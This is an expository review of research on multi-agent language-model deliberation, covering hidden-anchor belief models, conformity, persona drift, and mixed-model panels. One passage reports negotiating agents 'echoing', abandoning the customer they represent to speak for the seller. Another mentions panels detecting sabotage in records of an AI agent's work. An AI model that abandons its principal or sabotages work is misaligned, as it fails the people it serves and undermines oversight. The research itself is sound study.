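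Agents may also weigh arguments badly. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, found that pressure from a majority suppressed agents' own corrections. Better reasoning from a teammate didn't always help. In one set of puzzles, agents' correction rate was 80% when the stronger GPT-5 mini supplied the reasoning and 93% when GPT-4.1 mini did. The study suggests that weaker models cannot judge the quality of the reasoning they read. A panel of such models could have many arguments available and still not move in the direction they support.

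### The hidden-anchor model

If an agent's role and its peers' arguments affect its answers only to a limited extent, the model prior may affect them more. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tried to measure such an influence from how agents' answers change.

Pokharel and Dantu gave three agents a patient's symptoms and had each one list its five most likely diagnoses from a set of 42, with a probability and a short explanation for each. The agents then revised their lists over five rounds, each seeing its own previous answer and that of one neighbor in a ring. In each run, all three agents used the same model. Pokharel and Dantu tested three models on ten cases, with three runs per case.

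In the simplest averaging rule, an agent moves part of the way toward its neighbor in each round. Suppose three agents start by giving the correct diagnosis probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Any average of these numbers lies between 0.50 and 0.60, and later rounds only average numbers already in that range, so the agents never leave it. A second rule, developed by Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, also pulls each agent back toward its first answer. That answer is in the range too, so the agents still stay within it.

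The real agents often broke this limit. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value. To account for this, Pokharel and Dantu added a pull toward a fixed hidden position, the agent's anchor:

new belief = old belief + α × (neighbor's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)

Here α is the strength of the neighbor's influence and β the strength of the anchor. If an agent at 0.60 has a neighbor at 0.50 and α is 0.2, the agent falls to 0.58 without an anchor. With an anchor at 0.95 and a β of 0.34, it also gains 0.34 × 0.35, or about 0.12, so it moves away from its neighbor and ends at 0.70.

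Nobody can observe an anchor directly, so Pokharel and Dantu inferred its position and strength by finding the values that best fitted the recorded changes. A formula with more adjustable values will nearly always fit past data better, so they also fitted it to two runs of each case and used it to predict the third. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always predicting the average change.

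| Model | Score with anchor | Better score of the two averaging rules | Cases where the anchor model predicted best | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 7 of 10 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.94 | 0.13 | 2 of 10 | 27% |

The anchor clearly improves the predictions for Llama. For Qwen3-32B, it gives the best prediction in most cases but doesn't improve the average score. For gpt-oss-20b, it makes the predictions much worse.

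The estimated strength of the anchor was nearly the same for all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but its position differed. Llama's anchors were typically 0.33 outside the range of the agents' first answers, compared with only 0.10 for the other two models. An agent whose anchor is close to its first answer mostly keeps that answer, which the older rule already describes.

The anchor does not seem to pull panels toward the truth. Llama's panels moved the most but favored the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

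Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as the model's internal belief, but acknowledge that they inferred it from outputs and that their positive result rests on one model. The anchor could also reflect interaction between the agents, which exchanged explanations and may have grown more confident when a neighbor agreed, as Sunstein and Hastie think people do. If agreement or new arguments consistently pushed answers in one direction, the fitted anchor would include that effect. To isolate the prior, researchers could have agents revise their answers for five rounds without seeing a neighbor's responses and check whether the answers still move toward the anchor, as they should if it is real.

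### How an anchor can imitate polarization

Suppose four agents rate a proposal at 0, 1, 2 and 3, as in the repetition of the French students' experiment, and influence one another equally. Within each pair, this influence raises the lower rating by as much as it lowers the higher one, so the four ratings move closer together while their average stays at 1.5.

If they share an anchor, only the anchor moves the average. With a strength of 0.34 and an anchor at 3, the average rises by 0.34 × 1.5 = 0.51 in the first round, to 2.01. With an anchor at 0, it falls by the same amount.

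| Anchor | Average at start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.01 | 2.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The strength of 0.34 comes from medical diagnoses and may not apply to opinions, but the sign of the effect doesn't depend on it. In the first row, a group that leans in favor becomes more strongly in favor, which looks like group polarization even though no agent has learned an argument or tried to impress the others. In the last row, the same process looks like depolarization. Liu and colleagues found no polarization in such groups, but that doesn't rule out an anchor, because an anchor near the starting average would leave the average unchanged, as in the middle row.

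If a group moves beyond every member's starting position, simple averaging can't explain the shift, but an anchor still could. For example, if all four agents start at 1 and the anchor is at 3, they move to 1.68 and then to 2.13, much as the councillors did after sharing their arguments.

To distinguish the two explanations, researchers can give a group an initial lean opposed to the model's prior. For example, if a model without a role rates a proposal at +2, they can form a group whose members start at around −1 and let them talk. The group's average should fall below −1 if the group polarizes, but rise if the prior is pulling it. Starting the group at +1 wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because both predict a rise.

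Taubenfeld and colleagues came close to this test when they paired Republican role-players, who moved toward the prior whether or not an agent without a political role took part. The researchers then changed the prior by training Mistral 7B on a Republican role-player's 2,000 answers to 100 general political questions, each asked 20 times. When they repeated debates between a Republican, a Democrat and an agent without a political role, using the same personas, all three gave more Republican answers, rating climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious.

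Changing the prior is a much stronger test than observing a correlation, and it shows that the prior shapes what role-players say. It is weaker evidence of a pull during discussion, because the agents' ratings shifted throughout the debates. The debates also included both parties, so they didn't test like-minded groups.

Two other experiments suggest the opposite. In Ohagi's experiment, agents running on the same model ended at opposite extremes depending on where they started, which a fixed anchor can't easily explain.

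The second experiment's results are less clear. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) paired Llama 3.2 agents from the same party and found little sign that they became more extreme. When a neutral agent joined them, Republicans took stronger positions on illegal immigration, and Democrats did so on gun violence and abortion. The Republican result is more interesting because the neutral agent leaned toward the Democrats on immigration.

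However, the partisan agents were instructed to win over the neutral one, and another model scored them from their public statements. The scores may therefore reflect stronger advocacy rather than a changed position. In the Republican pairs without a neutral agent, one agent typically ignored its role and argued the other side, so adding the neutral agent may have kept the Republicans in character more than it made them extreme.

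*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) controls a model's leaning more directly, by adding a chosen bias to the probability that the model will produce one of two options on questions with no right answer. The same technique could set a prior against a group's starting majority. With only two options, though, it could show which side wins but not whether members become more extreme.

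### When a group overturns the preference of its members

Researchers need to know the prior to run the test, and asking a single agent may not reveal it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) showed that a group can settle on an option that its members disfavor when asked alone.

Flint and colleagues had agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly picked agents each chose one of two words, such as "straight" and "gay". They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers obtained the probability that a model would choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Running the language models directly gave closely similar results.

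They tested 11 pairs of words on four models. In some groups of 24, the agents started with a slight preference for one word, and the group settled on it much more often than that preference alone would suggest. In others, agents with no initial preference reliably settled on one of the two words. Sometimes the group reversed the preference. A single Llama agent favored "straight", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

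A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice and its response to experience are separate tendencies. A model might pick one word slightly more often when it has no history, but switch to the other more readily after a partner uses it. Over many encounters, the second tendency can outweigh the first. Groups running on different models can also settle on different words, even when the models have almost the same initial preference. For the words "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

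Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs. The figure rose to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. In a small panel, a few early choices can decide the outcome, so researchers need many runs to find the panel's underlying tendency.

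The first kind of result, in which a group magnifies what its members already prefer, resembles group polarization. But the agents earned points for choosing the same word, and in the main experiment they exchanged no reasons. A simple model of agents with fixed preferences also produces this magnification, but it cannot produce the reversals, which depend on how a language model responds to its recent history. In a version where agents briefly justified their choices, larger groups still developed stronger biases, although Flint and colleagues did not establish whether reversals also occurred.

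In an opinion experiment, the model's answer when asked alone therefore only partly predicts where a group will go without persuasion. A better baseline would also record how the model responds when peers state each position without giving reasons.

### Roles that give way

A model's prior can override the role its prompt assigns, and so can the other agent in the conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate as customer and seller over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, and also tested medical consultations. Across 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations, they looked for cases where one agent abandoned its role and began to speak for the other side. For example, a customer's agent booking a room started to offer packages as if it worked for the hotel.

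The failure rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the models and the kind of negotiation. Failures typically happened after seven or more turns. Reasoning models failed in 32.8% of conversations and other models in 37.7%, and increasing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Another model, GPT-4o, identified the failures, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

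Echoing would affect a debate differently from a pull toward the prior. A conservative agent that echoes a liberal one moves toward it, so a mixed panel converges. In a panel of two conservatives, an agent that copies its partner may not appear to have moved. Echoing would not make either panel more extreme than its most extreme member.

Models can also drift out of a role when they have no one to copy. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four current models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns and had judges rate the student's symptoms every four turns. No method eliminated the drift, but repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced it by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. A second model that monitored the student and corrected specific behaviors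 reduced it by 87%, but it worked from the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models kept to a persona when questioned directly but gradually lost it in free conversation. ADHD symptoms are not opinions, but the same gap would be a problem in a debate experiment. A role-player could give the same conservative rating in every questionnaire while its speeches became more liberal, so the researchers would record a different opinion from the one its peers heard.

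### What might take the place of an opinion

Some models keep their roles better. GPT-5 had the lowest average echoing rates in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, and Llama-3.1-70B echoed in only 9.1% of conversations. But Llama-3.1-70B was also the model whose diagnoses moved furthest from their starting range. The tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that staying in a role and staying near a first answer are separate abilities. Steadiness helps only up to a point, because an agent that never changes its position can't polarize.

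A model's prior is also more durable than many human opinions. It is present in every conversation and can provide the shared leaning that group polarization requires. But ordinary discussion does not alter the model, so the prior does not retain what an agent learned from its peers. Taubenfeld and colleagues had to retrain the model to change its prior.

During a discussion, the transcript serves as most of a model's memory. Before its first reply in a debate, Qwen3.8-27B assigned a 45.9% probability to the answer it had chosen when Qian presented it with the question alone. Once the prompt also included the model's own earlier answer, the probability was 93.0%. Some of the difference may be because the model had reasoned before choosing its answer but could not reason when these probabilities were measured. Even so, much of the position's apparent firmness seems to come from its presence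 in the prompt. Without the transcript, the next conversation starts again from the model's prior and its role.

The lack of lasting opinions does not prevent a panel from polarizing. Researchers measure group polarization at the end of a discussion, when the transcript is still available, and some human shifts fade too, as they did among the rich participants in Lyon. It matters more for interpreting the result, because a panel's average might move outward in every session without any agent starting the next one more extreme.

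Developers can make a change last by saving notes from one conversation and adding them to later prompts. An agent that has saved a rating of +3 for the tram line will probably give it again. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) point out in *BeliefShift* that when a system remembers its users, retrieving a person's past statement does not show that the person still believes it. Likewise, an agent that repeats its saved rating may only be copying a number.

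An experiment could separate the two by saving only the arguments from a discussion for some agents and only the final rating for others. If the agents with only the arguments reach the more extreme rating again, and abandon it when someone refutes those arguments, their notes work much as a person's memory does in the argument-pool model.

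## Do panels of different models conform less?

Agents that run on the same model share a prior, which may pull them all toward the same answer. Agents in a mixed panel have different priors, so they may disagree more before the discussion, and they may also give in to one another less often during it. Either difference would make the panel's final answers more varied, but only giving in less often would mean that the agents conform less.

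### Policy questions

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested mixed panels on questions without a right answer. In Sela's system, the AI Council, three agents debate a policy question, each arguing for one option. Seven other agents, called evaluators, then read the whole debate and rank the three options. Each evaluator is prompted to judge by one value, such as security, simplicity or willingness to take risks. If evaluators with conflicting values still choose the same option, the panel no longer shows the trade-offs between those values, a failure that Sela calls artificial consensus.

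Sela ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on housing. The child welfare options were intensive support to keep families together, placing children outside the home, and standard practice. The housing options were rent control, looser zoning with incentives to build, and public housing funded by new taxes. In 50 deliberations, all the agents ran on Mistral-7B. In the other 70, each evaluator ran on a different model of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

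Sela measures agreement by "first-choice concentration". With seven evaluators and three options, it is

(*v* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3),

where *v* is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option. An even split would give each option 7/3 votes, so the measure is zero at that point and 100% when all seven evaluators agree. (The paper's printed formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the values it lists require the unrounded number.) Seven votes can't divide evenly among three options, so the lowest possible value is 14.3%.

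| Votes for the most popular option | Concentration |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 35.7% |
| 5 | 57.1% |
| 6 | 78.6% |
| 7 | 100% |

A concentration below one third is therefore possible even though the leading option always has more than a third of the votes. The averages were:

| Question | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (about 5.6 votes) | 46.1% (about 4.5 votes) |
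| Housing | 46.0% (about 4.5 votes) | 22.9% (about 3.4 votes) |

On both questions, the leading option lost about one vote in seven when the panel used different models, and both reductions are statistically significant. On housing, the most frequent winner also changed, from public housing, which won 23 of the 25 same-model deliberations, to rent control, which won 15 of the 35 mixed ones to public housing's 12. On child welfare, intensive support won all 25 same-model deliberations and 32 of the 35 mixed ones, so models from different developers can still share a strong leaning.

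The comparison depends heavily on Mistral-7B, the only model Sela used for same-model panels. One evaluator in the mixed panel also ran on Mistral-7B, and it chose public housing in 91% of the housing deliberations and intensive support in 94% of the child welfare deliberations. Those same options won almost every time when all the agents ran on Mistral-7B. The same-model panels may therefore have reproduced one model's preferences, and copies of a model with weaker preferences might have agreed less.

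Sela also tested the models beforehand to assign their roles. Each model answered policy prompts from every viewpoint, and Sela gave each role to the model that used the most words typical of that role, such as "safety" and "proven" for security. The mixed panels had models picked to suit their roles, while the same-model panels used Mistral-7B for everything. The debating agents' models also differed between the two kinds of panel, so the evaluators read different debates.

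Less agreement isn't necessarily better, because evaluators can also disagree when one misunderstands its role. Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value. When the assigned values should have conflicted, both evaluators reasoned faithfully and disagreed in only 34.3% of cases, on both housing and child welfare. Sela ran this check only on the mixed panels, so there is no comparable figure for same-model panels.

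### Initial disagreement and resistance to peers

The main limitation of Sela's result is that the evaluators never saw one another's rankings or reasons. They had no chance to conform, so the lower concentration reflects different initial judgments, not resistance to peers.

Different models give more varied answers than copies of the same model when they work alone. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as to name a city or a color. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, two different models 37% of the time, and two people 14% of the time. Using different models therefore closed about half the gap in agreement between copies and people.

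Suppose that these pairs of models talked, and that one agent gave in to the other in half of their disagreements. Copies would end up agreeing 79% of the time and different models 68.5% of the time. The mixed pairs would look more independent, even though their agents gave in just as readily. To measure resistance, researchers need to count how often agents give in only in cases where they disagree at the start.

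In earlier versions of the system, Sela let evaluators see one another's views, with poor results. When evaluators read summaries of all the others' critiques and reconsidered, they tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticized, and agreement rose. In the next version, each evaluator saw a critique only from another evaluator with a conflicting value, but even a single counterargument could make it abandon its position. When evaluators instead reread their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten test runs.

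Sela concludes that models of this size either fully keep or fully abandon their position. This suggests that the variety gained by mixing models might not last through a conversation. Sela recommends keeping evaluators apart, which is sensible for a system meant to display disagreement.

### Questions with right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose same-model teams often settled on the majority's answer, also tested two mixed teams on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Each team had ten agents, five on each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the third and last round, 64.6% to 85.0% of the agents gave the most common answer among their peers, including agents that already held it. Only 21.9% to 37.5% changed their answer in that round, so the share that switched to their peers' answer was much smaller than the share that gave it.

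The table compares each mixed team with the average of the two same-model teams built from its models. It also shows each mixed team's accuracy after debate and after its agents reconsidered their answers without seeing any peers' answers.

| Mixed team and task | Agents matching the majority | Average of the two same-model teams | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
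| Qwen and Llama, mathematics | 65.2% | 65.9% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, multiple choice | 81.5% | 77.9% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, mathematics | 64.6% | 42.5% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama and Ministral, multiple choice | 85.0% | 75.4% | 48.0% | 54.5% |

Mixing models did not clearly reduce agreement with the majority. The mixed team's agreement matched the average of its same-model counterparts in one case and was higher in the other three.

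The mixed teams were less accurate than the best same-model team in six of eight comparisons, but three of those six come from the runs without peers, where agents had no one to conform to. Half of each mixed team ran on a weaker model, which by itself could explain much of the gap. Comparing the last two columns is a better way to judge the effect of peers. Debate lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 6.5 points in three cases and raised it by 12 points in the fourth.

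The fourth case, Llama and Ministral on mathematics, is an exception. The team scored 22.7 points higher in debate than the best same-model team. Its agreement with the majority also rose furthest above its counterparts' average, and following the majority can help when the majority is right.

All these results come from a single run with 100 questions per task, and one looks suspicious. Before any discussion, the Qwen and Llama team had at least one right answer to 19.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama. A team with five copies of each should not do so much worse than ten copies of either, so the mixed team may have received harder problems.

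*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested more combinations, using groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 comparisons for mixed groups and in six of the nine for same-model groups, which is nearly the same proportion. Many of the changes were small, but two Llama agents and a weaker Mistral agent fell from 58.2% to 50.2% on common-sense questions, while three Llama agents fell from 63.0% to 58.6%. Having a majority of stronger agents did not reliably prevent a loss of accuracy.

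Yao and colleagues came closer to measuring resistance, because they looked at questions where the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. Their "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of these questions on which the group failed to end up unanimously right. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, with these results for debates without a judge:

| Group | Collapse rate, general knowledge | Collapse rate, common sense |
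|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 62.7% | 81.7% |
| Two Llama | 62.1% | 86.4% |
| One of each | 55.3% | 80.4% |
| Three Qwen | 31.7% | 43.4% |
| Three Llama | 36.6% | 49.4% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27.5% | 43.3% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 33.3% | 51.6% |

The mixed pairs and the groups with two Qwen agents did slightly better than the same-model groups of their size, but the groups with two Llama agents did not. The measure also counts a debate as a collapse when one agent keeps the right answer and the other keeps the wrong one, even though neither has conformed. A lower collapse rate can therefore mean that agents with wrong answers gave in more often, rather than that agents with right answers gave in less often.

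On common-sense questions, the mixed pair had the lowest collapse rate but also the lowest accuracy, at 81.0% compared with 83.6% and 83.7% for the other two pairs. This could happen if different models disagree more often to begin with, because the pair fails to resolve most disagreements correctly.

### Slower convergence

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Han, Tan and colleagues had groups of seven agents judge whether news claims were true. The groups ranged from all GPT-3.5 to all GPT-4o, the stronger model. Mixed groups took more rounds to agree than single-model groups, and groups with a GPT-4o majority were more accurate. The accuracy result may only mean that groups usually adopt the majority's answer and that a GPT-4o majority is more often right, so it doesn't quite show that mixed groups follow the stronger model.

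The slower convergence is also weak evidence of resistance, because a formula determined whether each agent changed its answer. After each round, it combined the agent's answer with its peers' answers, weighted by how confident each agent said it was. An agent's own answer got three times the weight of any one peer's, so if all seven were equally confident, an agent would switch only when at least five of its six peers disagreed with it. Different models are likely to start out more divided, and under this rule a more divided group will take longer to agree even if its members are no more stubborn.

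In another arrangement, a central agent read reports from two sets of agents, one running on its own model and one on a different model. Its verdict matched 80% to 88% of the answers from its own model and 69% to 78% of the others. The reports carried no model names, so labels can't explain the difference. Han and colleagues suggest the central agent favored reasoning that resembled its own. But copies of a model tend to reach the same answer independently, so the central agent may have agreed with its copies before it read their reports.

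### Mixed groups that gained from talking

The strongest evidence for mixing models comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They formed groups of three from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all small, inexpensive models. Each agent first answered alone. The three then chatted for up to ten rounds and were told to try to reach consensus. Their messages averaged seven words.

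The groups did this for four tasks: using 14 photographs to estimate how many disks were in a jar, judging whether each of 100 papers deserved acceptance at a machine-learning conference, looking for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting results at the 2026 World Cup. In every task, the answer they agreed on was more accurate than the average of their three initial answers. On the World Cup, their combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the prices on a prediction market.

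| Task | Did mixed groups gain from talking? | Did copies of one model gain? | Best single model compared with mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disks | Yes | No | Gemini more accurate |
| Judging papers | Yes | No | Claude more accurate |
| Detecting sabotage | Yes | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Forecasting the World Cup | Yes | Not tested | Gemini more accurate |

For the first two tasks, the researchers also formed groups of three copies of each model. None of these groups gained significantly from talking. In the disk task, a statistical comparison favored no effect over some effect by about four to one for GPT-5-nano and about six to one for the other two models. The difference between mixed and same-model groups is less clear for papers, where the comparison covered only 20 papers. The mixed groups' gain was just significant, and the gain for copies of Claude narrowly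 missed significance.

The best model working alone still beat the mixed groups in three of the four tasks. Gemini was best at disks and forecasts but the least accurate of the three models at detecting sabotage, so it would have been hard to choose the right model in advance. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues therefore recommend mixed groups when nobody can identify the best model beforehand.

The mixed groups' answers improved even though their members converged almost completely, as their instructions encouraged. All 600 groups that judged papers reached consensus, as did 149 of the 150 that looked for sabotage. When the researchers later asked the agents in the sabotage task for individual ratings and told them they could give any value, the agents repeated their group's rating in 417 of 447 cases.

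### Correlated errors

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing answers gives them little opportunity to correct one another. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that three agents are equally accurate on average, and that a share *r* of their squared error comes from mistakes they all make in the same direction. Averaging their answers reduces the squared error to

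*r* + (1 − *r*)/3

of what it was. If the agents share none of their error, averaging cuts it to a third. If they share 90% of it, averaging cuts it only to 93%.

Using models from different companies lowers *r*, but not to zero. In the disk task, the three models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The average squared error was 0.230 for their single answers and 0.195 for the average of each group's first answers, or about 85% as much. By the formula, the models shared roughly 77% of their error. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the researchers averaged the answers on the same logarithmic scale they used to measure error.

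Ballestero and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models' wrong answers are highly correlated. A unanimous verdict from three companies' models is thus better evidence than one from three copies of the same model, but much weaker than one from three independent judges.

Discussion reduced the mixed groups' error further, from 0.195 to 0.164, possibly because the most accurate member had the most influence. This seems to have happened on some questions in Chuang and colleagues' groups of simulated partisans. Copies of one model can't gain much this way, because none of them is consistently better than the others. Gemini was by far the best at this task, so researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the agreed answers were closer to Gemini's first estimate than the averages were.

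Groups that talked improved more than agents that only saw their partners' estimates and revised their own. But the groups that talked also had more rounds in which to adjust, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra improvement came from arguments.

### Model, persona, information and label

Most of these studies changed which models were on the panel, but agents can differ in other ways. The table lists the experiments in this section by what they deliberately varied.

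| Kind of diversity | What differs between agents | Studies that varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The underlying language model | All seven |
| Persona | The role or background in the prompt | Yao and colleagues; Ballestero and colleagues |
| Information | The facts or arguments each agent receives | None |
| Label | What the prompt tells an agent about the others | Ballestero and colleagues |

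Sela gave the evaluators different values in both kinds of panel, so the values alone can't explain why the mixed panels agreed less. Three evaluators shared one value, security, but ran on different models. On child welfare, the Gemma2-9B evaluator consistently favored established methods, while the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B evaluator often drifted into arguments about performance. Changing the model can therefore change an agent's behavior even when the persona stays the same.

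Personas seem to add less variety than models do. Ballestero and colleagues told models they would earn a reward only if their answer differed from another player's. Copies of one model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 9% for different models and 4% for people. The researchers then gave the models 50 personas based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of their human participants. The personas made the models' answers somewhat more like people's, but copies were still much worse than people at avoiding each other's answers. Across all pairs of models, personas did not improve performance on this task.

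The models could produce many other answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model gave the same answer only 12% of the time. A panel of copies might therefore vary more if each agent listed many arguments and drew some from the list than if each received a different biography.

Personas that told agents how to argue, rather than who they were, also had modest effects. Yao and colleagues gave pairs of agents instructions on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". On common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% for two Qwen agents and from 79.0% to 82.1% for a Qwen agent and a Llama agent. The mixed pair did best when both agents were troublemakers, but was still less accurate than two Qwen agents with ordinary instructions.

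Ballestero and colleagues varied the label by telling models that the other player was either an identical copy or another person. On average, this changed how often they matched by no more than two percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. The players never saw each other's answers, so this is little evidence about whether a label changes how an agent responds to a peer's answer. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models did see peers' answers, and a correct answer from an outsider could strengthen a wrong majority. This is a risk for mixed panels with visible names.

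A panel can vary in several of these ways at once. When Dietrich compared TRUST's mixed panel with same-model panels, both the models and the names the advocates could see changed.

### Opposing arguments

Human diversity works by bringing in opposing arguments, but none of the experiments in this section shows whether different models bring different arguments to a panel. Sela's evaluators reached opposing conclusions about housing: those judging by performance or willingness to take risks mostly chose looser zoning, while those judging by security mostly chose rent control. But they had all read the same debate, so they may have weighed the same arguments differently. If so, the argument-pool model predicts that talking to each other would change their views little.

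The mixed groups that counted disks gained because their members made partly different mistakes, which is also an old explanation for why human crowds estimate well. Members did not need to argue an opposing case, and their seven-word messages left little room to do so.

Human groups also show why conforming less is a poor test of whether diversity works. When opposing councillors end up neutral because they have heard one another's arguments, measuring only agreement would not distinguish this from giving in without thinking.

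A fair comparison of same-model and mixed panels would start both with the same amount of disagreement. Researchers could ask each model about rent control many times, then form panels of both kinds with equal numbers of agents for and against it. Each agent would list its arguments before the discussion. If the mixed panels have more arguments that only some members list, the argument-pool model predicts that their members will move toward one another more than members of the same-model panels will.
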